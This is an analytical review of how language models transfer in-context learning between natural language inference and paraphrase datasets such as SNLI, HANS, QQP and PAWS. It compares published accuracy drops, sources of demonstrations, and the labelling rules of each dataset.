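| A complete clause | The pilot slept. | Because the pilot slept, the judge left. | If the pilot slept, the judge left. |

GPT-4o scores well above the 50% that a model relying entirely on overlap would get. Even if all its HANS errors fell on the half of the items where overlap is misleading, it would still get 76% of that half right. The same worst case gives 46% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which would mean that overlap misled it more often than not. Honda and Oka report only overall accuracy, so the true figures for that half could be higher. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports accuracy on the two halves of HANS separately, which is more informative.

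A similar calculation for PAWS gives a worse result. If GPT-4o recognises 90% of the true paraphrases, which make up 31.3% of the QQP version, an overall score of 65% means that it accepts about 46% of the non-paraphrases as paraphrases.

It is unclear why GPT-4o copes with the rearranged sentences in HANS but not those in PAWS. HANS sentences are short and plain, and the label depends on whether one statement follows from another. QQP demonstrations are labelled by whether two questions "ask the same thing", and Quora users phrase the same question in many loosely equivalent ways. A model may learn from these demonstrations to overlook small differences, which is the wrong approach for PAWS. Some of the gap may also come from PAWS labels that a careful reader would dispute.

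### Why DeepSeek-R1-8B does better on HANS

DeepSeek-R1-8B scores 15 points higher on HANS than on SNLI, the source of its demonstrations, and Honda and Oka do not explain why. Its SNLI score is unusually low, almost 26 points below the next-lowest model's in their tests, while its HANS score is unremarkable, slightly above Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

Much of the difference probably comes from the number of labels. The model gets about 40% of SNLI items wrong. If those errors are spread evenly over the possible wrong answers, a third of them confuse neutral with contradiction, which HANS does not distinguish. With two-way scoring, the model would then get 73% on SNLI, or 70% if entailment also made up half of the items, as it does in HANS. On these assumptions, the labels account for about ten of the fifteen points. They account for more if the model is especially bad at telling neutral from contradiction.

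But DeepSeek-R1-8B also scores five points higher on NAN than on SNLI, and six points higher on the stress tests. Both datasets keep three labels, so something about SNLI itself seems to cause trouble. SNLI's contradictions may depend on assuming that the premise and hypothesis describe the same photo. If two dogs are running through a field, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false only if "the pets" are those dogs at that moment. A more literal reader could answer neutral. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, may be prone to reading this literally. This is a guess that a breakdown of its SNLI errors by label would test. Answers that the scoring program could not parse may also have contributed, though it is unclear why they would be more common on SNLI.

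### Five older models

Honda and Oka took their design from He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, who also used eight demonstrations and four runs. Their five models are older, and their plain results (again in % accuracy) are more varied:

| Model | SNLI | HANS | Total drop | QQP | PAWS | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
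| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 54.0 | 5.8 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 1.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | 67.1 | 71.0 | −3.9 | 76.9 | 57.7 | 19.2 |
| Vicuna 30B | 65.2 | 69.4 | −4.2 | 81.8 | 69.7 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.3 | 65.7 | 3.6 | 80.8 | 44.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.9 | 72.4 | −0.5 | 81.5 | 42.9 | 38.6 |

Like DeepSeek-R1-8B, three of the five other models score higher on HANS than on SNLI, but none does so on NAN, PISP or the stress tests. This fits the label-count explanation, because a model that is mediocre at the three-way task gains from a two-way test. It also suggests that DeepSeek-R1-8B's better scores on NAN and the stress tests are specific to that model.

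PISP was much harder than HANS for these older models, which lost between 14 and 37 points on it. Mistral 7B scored 23%, below the 33% expected from random guessing with three equally common labels. Such a low score suggests that misleading wording in the hypotheses influenced its answers.

Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o shows again that the total drop is not very informative by itself. GPT-4o scores almost 16 points higher on HANS, but its drop from SNLI to HANS is larger because it improved even more on SNLI. On paraphrase detection, GPT-4o's accuracy is only two points higher on QQP but 22 points higher on PAWS, the challenge set, so its drop is roughly half as large.

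Prompted models lose heavily on PAWS, except for Mistral 7B, which drops only 1.6 points from its QQP score. This small drop is probably not a sign of robustness. Always answering no would give almost exactly the model's 68.3% on PAWS, and would score only about seven points below it on QQP. A model with a strong tendency to answer no would produce this pattern without understanding scrambled questions.

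### The dataset pairs of 2020 to 2022

Before prompting became common, researchers had built many pairs of source and test datasets for fine-tuned models. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected pairs from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022 and kept 101, which used 13 source datasets. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and prompted Mistral-7B with eight demonstrations.

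On 14 of the pairs, at least one fine-tuned model scored above 90% on the source dataset and lost no more than three points on the test dataset. Many of these pairs consist of two review datasets, but inference datasets appear too. After fine-tuning on MNLI, T5-11B (11 billion parameters) scored 91.5% on MNLI and 90.2% on SNLI. Gupta and colleagues argue that further work on these pairs is unlikely to teach researchers much about robustness.

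Fine-tuned models lost much of their accuracy on the challenge set PAWS. T5-11B, which again lost least, fell from 92.1% on QQP to 50.8% on PAWS. On HANS, another challenge set, results varied by type of item. Among models with high accuracy on their source dataset, the best scores were 98.9% where the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order, 70.3% where it is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and 71.2% where it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. The same table gives 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be an error. The three parts are equal in size, so the overall score could not exceed about 80%.

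The source dataset also made a large difference. T5-11B trained on WANLI scored 78.3% on WANLI and 92.0% on HANS. Two-way labels raise the HANS score here as well, but the model also scored 97.8% on the unbroken-run items.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar weakness on simpler paraphrase tests, so it is not limited to PAWS. Their models all scored above 89% on QQP after training on it, but on seven of 53 small tests of basic abilities, no model scored above 60%. In one of the seven, two people ask whether it is normal for animals to eat soy, and one mentions a pet cat while the other mentions a pet monkey. The correct answer is that the questions are duplicates.

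### Mistral-7B on the same pairs

The prompted Mistral-7B scored below 70% when the demonstrations and test items came from the same inference dataset, which was not unusual for a model of its size. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) cites two other studies in which Mistral-7B scored about 67% and 63% on MNLI. Gupta and colleagues considered a model ready for stress testing only if it scored at least 85% on its source dataset. By that standard, Mistral-7B's source accuracy was too low for its drops on inference to mean much.

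Their tables are also inconsistent. In one, Mistral-7B scores 40.7% on QQP and 30.3% on PAWS, a drop of 10.4 points. In another, it scores 57.2% on PAWS with a drop of 21.2 points, which implies about 78% on QQP. He and colleagues found a drop of 1.6 points for Mistral 7B, though they may have used a different version of the model.

The lower pair of scores seem to come from a prompt that failed. A model that always answered yes would score about 37% on QQP and 31% on PAWS, and Mistral-7B scores close to both. In the same results, it scores between 50.01% and 50.04% on all three parts of HANS, as a model would if it gave the same answer almost every time. Gupta and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy. Whatever its cause, published drops for roughly the same model on the same two datasets range from 2 to 21 points, which is a good reason not to rely on any single figure.

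The higher QQP score is still useful for one comparison, because Gupta and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on Twitter PPDB, a set of paraphrase candidates from Twitter:

| Source → test dataset | Kind of change | Source accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP → Twitter PPDB | New text | 78.4 | 80.2 |
| QQP → PAWS | Challenge set | 78.4 | 57.2 |
| MNLI → SNLI | New text | 59.9 | 59.5 |
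| IMDB → Yelp (sentiment) | New text | 95.1 | 97.5 |

Mistral-7B lost no accuracy when moved from Quora questions to tweets (Twitter PPDB), but it lost 21 points on Quora questions with their words rearranged (PAWS). The fine-tuned models show the same contrast, since their smallest drop was 3.2 points on Twitter PPDB and 41.3 on PAWS. A working prompt should therefore lose much less accuracy on ordinary text from a new source than the PAWS results suggest, unless that text contains many near-identical sentences with different meanings. However, the evidence for prompting comes from one weak model, and Honda and Oka included no ordinary neighbouring dataset like Twitter PPDB.

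### Newer models

The models in these experiments are several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the HANS or PAWS comparison on current ones. Researchers still use the datasets, but often to test training methods. For example, *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) uses HANS and SNLI to test models trained on MNLI. Dikaios and colleagues study prompting, but with small, older open models, and they ask about the number and labels of the demonstrations rather than a change of dataset.

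Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that natural language datasets are poorly suited to measuring this transfer because nobody can draw precise boundaries between their distributions. They instead used artificial grammars, putting strings from one grammar in the prompt and testing whether the model assigned higher probability to correct strings than to incorrect ones. To create neighbours at controlled distances, they changed between one and five of the grammar's rules. Models with up to 13 billion parameters generalised only to grammars close to the original. This supports the idea that the loss grows with distance, but we can't infer much from strings of digits about how many points a model would lose on paraphrases.

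A larger model fine-tuned on a few examples still loses accuracy on a neighbouring dataset. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2, fine-tuned on 128 SNLI examples, scored 98.0% on SNLI but 66.7% on HANS.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports the one recent score on PAWS itself, 85.0% on 8,000 pairs. The QQP version has only 677 evaluation pairs, so these almost certainly come from the Wikipedia version, where always answering no would get about 56%. The score shows that a model can do well on rearranged sentences, but it cannot be compared directly with GPT-4o's 65% on rearranged Quora questions. Measuring a total drop would also require Jev's accuracy on the dataset that supplied its demonstrations, if it was given any.

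## Do demonstrations from the test dataset do better, and do any demonstrations beat none?

Changing only the source of the demonstrations, with the test dataset fixed, usually has little effect on accuracy. For three models tested on ANLI and WANLI, replacing each dataset's own demonstrations with MNLI ones changed accuracy by less than a point. This suggests that hard items, rather than unsuitable demonstrations, cause most of the drop between inference datasets. But in the same tests, the two OpenAI models gained little from demonstrations of any kind, so unsuitable ones had little benefit to remove. At least one study reports that demonstrations from the wrong distribution noticeably hurt performance. None of these experiments used HANS or PAWS demonstrations, so they don't show how much of the drop from QQP to PAWS comes from the prompt.

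### Reading comprehension

Si and colleagues made the comparison on MRQA, a collection of reading-comprehension datasets in a shared format, where the answer is a phrase from a passage. They used six of the datasets as sources and six others as tests. They ran GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) on all six test datasets with the same eight source examples in the prompt, then again with eight examples from each test dataset's own training data. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference answer.

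| Test dataset | Text | Source demonstrations | Own demonstrations | Demonstration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | Biomedical articles | 86.2 | 85.9 | −0.3 |
| DROP | Wikipedia, with questions that need counting or arithmetic | 67.7 | 68.9 | 1.2 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 70.5 | 69.7 | −0.8 |
| RACE | English exams | 69.0 | 65.4 | −3.6 |
| RE | Wikipedia sentences about single facts | 89.3 | 91.0 | 1.7 |
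| TextbookQA | School science textbooks | 84.8 | 82.1 | −2.7 |

Si and colleagues report the same average score on the test datasets, 77.2, for demonstrations from the source datasets and from the test datasets, a tie they call surprising. But the six scores with source demonstrations average 77.9, so either the published average or one of the scores is wrong. If the scores are right, source demonstrations did slightly better. The model averaged 79.8 on the six source datasets, so its score fell by 1.9 points when the same demonstrations were used on the test datasets. The test datasets were about 2.6 points harder, and using source demonstrations recovered about 0.7 points of that.

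The losses on individual datasets are less consistent. The model did 3.6 points better on RACE with borrowed examples than with RACE's own, but each condition used only one prompt, so the eight RACE examples may just have been poor ones by chance. The borrowed examples may also have had an advantage if they came from several of the six source datasets, because they would then have been more varied than eight SNLI captions. Still, the result agrees with the same model's small losses of 0.8 and 2.1 points on trivia and two-step questions with examples from Natural Questions.

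### MNLI examples on other inference datasets

The most direct evidence on inference comes from BOSS. Yuan and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The OpenAI models had instruction tuning, which is extra training in following written instructions, and LLaMA-7B did not. Each prompt included an instruction that named the task and the three possible labels. Yuan and colleagues then added no demonstrations, demonstrations from MNLI, or demonstrations from the test dataset's own training data. The inference results, in % accuracy, were:

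| Model | Demonstrations | MNLI | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 32.81 | 26.83 | 68.18 | 44.44 |
| LLaMA-7B | MNLI | 39.81 | 33.50 | 19.30 | 38.17 |
| LLaMA-7B | Test dataset's own | as above | 33.47 | – | 37.98 |
| text-davinci-003 | None | 69.74 | 48.44 | 37.40 | 52.24 |
| text-davinci-003 | MNLI | 71.21 | 50.88 | 55.33 | 53.32 |
| text-davinci-003 | Test dataset's own | as above | 49.91 | – | 53.06 |
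| gpt-3.5-turbo | None | 68.78 | 46.84 | 50.82 | 48.95 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | MNLI | 68.12 | 49.47 | 49.59 | 49.47 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Test dataset's own | as above | 49.72 | – | 49.46 |

ContractNLI has no score with its own demonstrations because several whole contracts would not fit in the prompt. For ANLI and WANLI, the scores are enough to split the total drop from MNLI:

| Model | Test dataset | Total drop | Difficulty difference | Demonstration loss |
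|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | ANLI | 6.31 | 6.34 | −0.03 |
| text-davinci-003 | ANLI | 20.33 | 21.30 | −0.97 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | ANLI | 18.65 | 18.40 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA-7B | WANLI | 1.64 | 1.83 | −0.19 |
| text-davinci-003 | WANLI | 17.89 | 18.15 | −0.26 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | WANLI | 18.65 | 18.66 | −0.01 |

The OpenAI models lost between 18 and 20 points, almost entirely because ANLI is harder. Using labelled ANLI examples in the prompt would not have improved their scores, though the total drop alone might suggest otherwise.

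The LLaMA-7B results are much weaker evidence, because a model that can't do the task with either set of demonstrations will show no difference between them. With MNLI demonstrations, LLaMA-7B's accuracy was 40% on MNLI and 34% on ANLI, which is about chance.

The OpenAI models also had little to lose because demonstrations from the test dataset barely helped them. ANLI's own demonstrations raised accuracy over the bare instruction by only 1.5 points for text-davinci-003 and 2.9 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and WANLI's own added less than a point for either. This could mean that MNLI examples transfer perfectly, or that these models hardly use the examples at all. The ANLI scores slightly favour transfer, since MNLI examples added 2.4 and 2.6 points there, about as much as ANLI's own. But these gains are close to the size of the sampling error.

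If the models answered the full test sets (3,200 items for ANLI and 5,000 for WANLI), a loss of five points would have shown up clearly, but the losses in the table are too small to distinguish from zero. The published description doesn't say how many demonstrations the prompts included or how much the results varied between different samples of demonstrations.

The changes on ContractNLI are far larger. MNLI demonstrations raised text-davinci-003 by 18 points, barely changed gpt-3.5-turbo, and lowered LLaMA-7B by 49. These changes probably reflect how often each model gave each label more than how well it read the contracts. Two smaller models in the same results, T0-3B and T5-3B, both scored exactly 46.29% without demonstrations, presumably by giving the same label every time. text-davinci-003 scored below 46.29% without demonstrations and above it with them. LLaMA-7B's 68% without demonstrations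 is hard to believe, since the model was at chance on ordinary sentence pairs. It can also process only 2,048 tokens at once, fewer than the average contract contains, so its 49-point drop is not a sensible measure of the harm done by MNLI demonstrations.

### Where the test dataset's own examples helped

BOSS reports both kinds of score for eight more test datasets, covering sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, question answering and recognizing names in text. Across all ten datasets and three models, the demonstration loss ranges from −5.3 to 6.3 points and averages less than 0.1. Demonstrations from the test dataset did better in 12 of the 30 comparisons.

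Yuan and colleagues conclude that examples from the source dataset are generally more effective, and that LLaMA-7B and text-davinci-003 do consistently worse with examples from the test dataset. Their results don't support "consistently", because each model did better with the test dataset's examples on three of the ten datasets. A safer reading is that using the test dataset's examples makes about no difference on average.

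They make an exception for question answering, and the NewsQA results support this. NewsQA contains questions about CNN articles, while the borrowed examples came from SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia passages. All three models did better with NewsQA's own examples, by 4.2 points for LLaMA-7B, 1.4 for text-davinci-003 and 6.3 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The F1 of gpt-3.5-turbo was 47.7 with no demonstrations, 50.4 with SQuAD examples and 56.6 with NewsQA examples, so the SQuAD examples produced less than a third of the gain that the NewsQA examples did.

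Yuan and colleagues suggest that the length of the samples or the style of the questions may be responsible. The scoring probably matters too. F1 penalises an answer that includes more or less of the passage than the reference does, and a few examples show the expected length better than an instruction to keep the answer short. In inference, the answer is one of three words that the instruction already lists, so examples aren't needed to show how long it should be.

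In sentiment analysis, demonstrations from another dataset sometimes worked better than ones from the test dataset. On SST's single-sentence film reviews, all three models did at least as well with demonstrations from Amazon product reviews as with demonstrations from SST, and LLaMA-7B did 5.3 points better. The Amazon reviews are longer, so their sentiment may be clearer, which would make them better demonstrations even for a different kind of text.

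### Swapped film reviews with meaningless labels

A model that already knows what "positive" and "negative" mean can classify a review without learning much from the demonstrations. To remove this help, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". The model could then learn what the labels meant only from the examples. They swapped demonstrations between two sets of film-review sentences, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, and tested four OpenAI models with 16 examples per label. The table lists the models from smallest to largest, with accuracy in %:

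| Demonstrations → test | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes → SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |
| Demonstration loss on SST-2 | 36 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| SST-2 → Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |

We know the demonstration loss only for SST-2, because no run tested Rotten Tomatoes with its own demonstrations. The bottom row shows total drops of 26, 28, 4 and 0 points from the SST-2 baseline.

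With Rotten Tomatoes examples, text-ada-001 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it apparently failed to match the labels to their meanings. This is surprising because both datasets consist of sentences about films, which makes this a mild change of source. Each score rests on only 100 test items, so the four-point loss for text-curie-001 could easily be chance, but the losses of 30 and 36 points are too large to be.

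The models could learn what the labels meant only from the demonstrations, so this is a demanding test of whether demonstrations transfer. The two largest models passed it, at least for this pair of datasets. The smallest models would presumably lose less with ordinary labels, because they could use the meanings of the label words.

### Evidence that borrowed demonstrations do harm

Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar (2025) came to a more pessimistic conclusion in *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested six families of open models on several classification tasks. The test items differed from the demonstrations in domain, in dialect, or in being adversarial. Accuracy dropped significantly compared with in-distribution performance, and it was lower when the prompt had more demonstrations. (They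 describe accuracy as "inversely proportional" to the number of demonstrations. Taken literally, this would mean that doubling the demonstrations halves the accuracy, so they presumably mean only that accuracy falls.)

They then replaced the demonstrations with a description of the test data. For ContractNLI, the prompt might explain that each premise is a non-disclosure agreement and each hypothesis is a claim about what the agreement requires. These prompts performed as well as few-shot prompts with in-domain examples.

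A significant drop could be two points or twenty, and a drop relative to in-distribution performance could be either a total drop or a demonstration loss. The comparison with in-domain examples suggests that the reported drop is the demonstration loss, or something close to it. The finding that accuracy falls as demonstrations are added is more informative. Hard test items would lower accuracy with any number of demonstrations, but they wouldn't explain why accuracy on those same items falls as the number grows. The extra demonstrations must be lowering accuracy, either because they come from the wrong source or because there are too many of them.

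If a description can replace suitable examples, much of what those examples provide is information about the kind of text to expect. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) measures how many demonstrations a task description is worth. But if there is any fixed chance that the description is irrelevant, its value without demonstrations has a limit, however specific it is. Demonstrations can raise that limit by showing whether the description applies. Without reasoning enabled, all the language models tested made far less use of a very specific description than an ideal statistical predictor would, but with reasoning, most came close to it. A detailed description may therefore help a current reasoning model more than it would help an older one.

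### How much do suitable demonstrations add?

Dikaios and colleagues always took the demonstrations from the dataset they tested on, so their results show what matching demonstrations add. They used MNLI and two datasets with two labels each, QNLI and SciTail. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and SciTail is based on science exam questions. They prompted five instruction-tuned models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, using ten random sets of up to 15 demonstrations.

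In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the highest F1 came from a prompt with at least one demonstration. This is only weak evidence that demonstrations help, because each combination had eight settings with demonstrations and only one without. If all nine settings were equally good and differed only by chance, the probability that the zero-shot setting never scored highest would be about one in six. The number of demonstrations often mattered little. On MNLI and SciTail, the scores of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stayed roughly level as demonstrations were added.

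Demonstrations from the test dataset sometimes hurt performance. On MNLI, a single example made Phi-4-mini give the same label to almost everything, and its scores stayed poor with up to five examples. With 15 examples it reached 80.7%, level with the best model in the study. On QNLI, Llama 3.1 8B did best with one entailment example, and its performance otherwise declined as the number of examples grew. Hatanpää and colleagues found that longer prompts lowered accuracy, and these results show that this can happen even when the demonstrations match the test data. Measuring how much of the harm comes from using another dataset's demonstrations therefore requires a comparison with the same number of matching ones.

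Some of the harm probably comes from the examples' labels. Dikaios and colleagues compared the mix of labels each model predicted with the true mix, using total variation distance, which is the share of predictions that would have to change for the two mixes to match. For Gemma 2 9B on MNLI, the distance rose from 1.4% without demonstrations to 12.2% after one example labeled neutral. For Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from 26% to 61%. An example borrowed from another dataset could shift a model's answers in the same way, and an experimenter who had not balanced the labels might then blame that dataset.

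Demonstrations from the source dataset beat an instruction alone in most cases. Of the 15 test datasets in BOSS, they did better on 14 for text-davinci-003 and 10 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For LLaMA-7B they did better on 7 of 12, leaving out three datasets on which the model never reached 1%. The results were weaker on natural language inference, where source demonstrations helped in six of nine cases and three of those gains were under 2.5 points.

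### Why the results disagree

Model size explains some of the disagreement. The losses Wei and colleagues found were concentrated in the two smallest models. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of these models, but GPT-3 models with the same names seem to have had about 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the GPT-3 model that shares text-curie's name had 6.7 billion. If the sizes match, the large losses disappear somewhere between one and seven billion parameters. Most open models that people tested in 2025 were around or above that range, so size alone probably doesn't explain what Hatanpää and colleagues found.

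An effect of model size also has some theoretical support. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues that in-context learning becomes more robust as a model's capacity grows. It analyzes transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, under a shift between the pre-training tasks and the test task. The demonstrations and the test item still come from the same task, so the theory doesn't directly cover demonstrations borrowed from another dataset.

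Whether demonstrations help depends on the model's family and size. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) compares zero-shot prompting with five conditions that use demonstrations. Llama 2 did worse with demonstrations in every condition, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 did better with them in at least four of the five conditions at every size from 3 to 72 billion. For Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, the larger of the two models usually did better with demonstrations and the smaller always did worse.

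The type of shift is a less convincing explanation, at least for two of the three types that Hatanpää and colleagues used. MRQA changes the domain, and GPT-3 lost nothing on average. ANLI is adversarial, and borrowed demonstrations lowered scores there by at most a quarter of a point. Dialect remains a possible explanation, since none of the other studies tested it. Very unsuitable text does lower scores. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that most models lost 3 to 16 points when random sentences replaced the inputs in the demonstrations, and that one model then did worse on multiple-choice tasks than with no demonstrations. Text from neighbouring datasets is evidently much closer to the right text than random sentences are.

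The number of demonstrations matters in at least one challenge-set test. In the small PAWS test by Si and colleagues, going from four QQP examples to 16 raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on QQP from 78.2% to 83.5% but lowered it on PAWS from 80.5% to 73.7%. This would be expected if the extra examples taught the model something specific to QQP, but the two prompts may also have had different mixes of labels, and there seems to have been only one prompt of each length. More demonstrations do not always hurt, since Wei and colleagues used 32 and their two largest models lost almost nothing.

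Instruction tuning probably explains why the source of the demonstrations made so little difference to the OpenAI models in BOSS. On SST, Amazon examples raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 46% to 59%. They raised text-davinci-003's accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's by two points, but both models already scored 77% with the instruction alone.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of instruction tuning more directly by comparing Google's PaLM models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. When they reversed all the labels in the demonstrations, PaLM followed the reversed examples and its accuracy fell as low as 31%. The tuned versions never fell clearly below chance, so they relied less on the examples and more on what the labels ordinarily mean. Tuning also improved accuracy with meaningless labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest model, but Wei and colleagues conclude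 that this effect was weaker than the increased reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings. A model that relies on its own understanding of "entailment" will lose less accuracy when the demonstrations come from the wrong dataset. It will also gain less from the right ones, especially if the makers of the test dataset meant something slightly different by the word.

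## How much of the loss comes from different labelling rules or from data the model has already seen?

Neither different labelling rules nor previously seen data accounts for most of the drop from QQP to PAWS, the largest reported. Part of that drop probably comes from a difference in what the two datasets count as a paraphrase. About 4–5% of items in SNLI and MNLI have disputed labels, enough to make small drops between inference datasets hard to interpret. If a model has already seen the test items, its losses will usually look smaller than they are, but the available tests show little sign of this for inference.

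### New inputs or a new rule

Kumar and Mishra's two kinds of shift, in the inputs and in the relation between inputs and labels, correspond to the two factors of a dataset's joint distribution over items *x* and labels *y*:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The right answer for any given pair stays the same if only *p*(*x*) changes between two datasets. If *p*(*y* | *x*) changes, the datasets' makers applied different labelling rules, and a model can be marked wrong for an answer that the source dataset's makers would have accepted. Interpreting the pair more accurately won't prevent these errors unless the prompt also conveys the new rule.

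We can rarely tell from scores alone which factor changed, because two datasets seldom contain the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they fine-tuned BERT on QQP and PAWS together. It still scored 90.5% on QQP, and its PAWS score rose from 33.5% to 85.0%. One classifier can therefore match most of the labels in both datasets, so the two labelling rules can't conflict badly on pairs that look alike. The rules could still differ, though, because BERT may have learned to recognise scrambled questions and judge only those strictly.

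A change in *p*(*x*) can also look like a change of rule. In *GAPX*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that paraphrase models transfer badly largely because each dataset's makers found their non-paraphrases differently, such as by using related questions for QQP and word swaps for PAWS. These differences could arise even if the makers agreed on what a paraphrase is. Zhou and colleagues trained separate models on paraphrases and non-paraphrases, and gave the non-paraphrase model less weight when a test pair looked unfamiliar. Across seven changes of dataset, this improved accuracy by 8.4% on average over standard fine-tuned models.

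### What counts as a paraphrase

Quora wanted a single page for each distinct question, so it defined duplicates as questions with the same intent, which is a looser standard than the same meaning. *Extracting and filtering paraphrases by bridging natural language inference and paraphrasing* (2021) gives the example of "How do I learn SQL?" and "Which is the best book for SQL?", which express the same wish to learn but ask for different things. MRPC's judges also had some latitude, since they decided whether two news sentences were close enough in meaning to be paraphrases.

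PAWS is stricter than QQP in practice, though Zhang and colleagues asked raters for the same yes-or-no judgment. The label usually depends on a single difference in word order, and they left out pairs that divided the raters. One excluded pair was a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three of the five raters said these were not paraphrases.

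A pair from the Hugging Face copy of QQP shows how labelling rules can conflict. One question is "What is the difference between a condo and a townhouse?" The other asks the same thing and adds "What are their similarities?"

- Under Quora's rule the answer is yes, and that is the label in the dataset. A page that answers the longer question also serves people who asked the shorter one.
- Under strict equivalence the answer is no, because a complete answer to the shorter question would leave out the similarities.

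A model that applies the strict rule to this pair is marked wrong on QQP. If the pair is instead used as a demonstration in a prompt for PAWS, it gives the model an example of overlooking a real difference between two questions. It is also hard to infer from a few examples which differences Quora's rule allows. Two questions about a first date count as duplicates even though one also asks when it was, but a question about the best places to visit in Dublin does not count as a duplicate of one about free places.

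Fine-tuned models see enough examples to learn a dataset's labelling conventions. Fine-tuned BERT, a model from 2018, scores about seven points higher on QQP than GPT-4o does with eight demonstrations, although GPT-4o is much better at reading comprehension. Some of BERT's advantage must come from shortcuts, but some probably comes from having learned what Quora's labellers counted as duplicates. If GPT-4o had learned this too, its QQP score would have been higher, and its drop from QQP to PAWS might have been larger.

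### Asking for a paraphrase in three ways

Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, tested how much the definition matters by changing two or three words of a prompt. They asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, whether two sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". They repeated each wording with four demonstrations from the Wikipedia version of PAWS, two per label. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on their ten datasets. The last column shows the results for the "paraphrases" wording with PAWS demonstrations.

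| Dataset | Contents | "Paraphrases" | "Semantically equivalent" | "Expressing the same content" | With PAWS demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | PAWS pairs in seven languages | 44.7 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 39.0 |
| MRPC | News sentences | 23.6 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 33.2 |
| STS-H | Very similar sentences, newly labelled | 56.2 | 37.6 | 41.7 | 44.7 |
| SNLI | Non-paraphrases only | 7.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
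| ANLI | Non-paraphrases only | 13.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| XNLI | Non-paraphrases only, five languages | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| STS | Non-paraphrases only | 12.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| SICK | Non-paraphrases only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| TRUE | Paraphrases only, from annotation guidelines | 9.0 | 34.7 | 35.3 | 29.9 |
| SIMP | Paraphrases only, the same text at two reading levels | 14.7 | 47.3 | 37.5 | 33.3 |

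No wording is best for both PAWS-X and MRPC. "Semantically equivalent" lowers the error on PAWS-X by four points but raises it on MRPC by 22 points, to well above the 33% error rate from always answering yes. This is because "semantically equivalent" and "the same content" make the model answer yes less often than "paraphrases" does. On PAWS's English training pairs, 44% of which are paraphrases, the model answered yes to 79% when the prompt used "paraphrases" and 56% when it used "the same content".

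The PAWS demonstrations had much the same effect as stricter wording in the prompt. With the "paraphrases" prompt, they cut the error on PAWS-X by almost six points but raised it on MRPC by almost ten. When the prompt already said "semantically equivalent", adding them barely changed the MRPC error (45.9% to 45.2%). This suggests that the model mainly learned how strict to be from the four pairs.

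However, strictness explains only some of the errors on PAWS. The most accurate combination, the wording "expressing the same content" with PAWS demonstrations, still got 33.2% of examples wrong, compared with 44.7% for the plainest prompt, so about three quarters of the errors remained. The model was small and ran at reduced numerical precision, so a more capable model might gain more from a prompt that states the right rule.

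### Where entailment begins

SNLI and MNLI have separate labels for neutral and contradiction, while RTE and HANS combine them into one. A model that calls a contradiction neutral is marked wrong on SNLI, but the same confusion doesn't affect its score on RTE or HANS. It therefore can't explain a low score on those two datasets, though a disagreement about what counts as entailment could.

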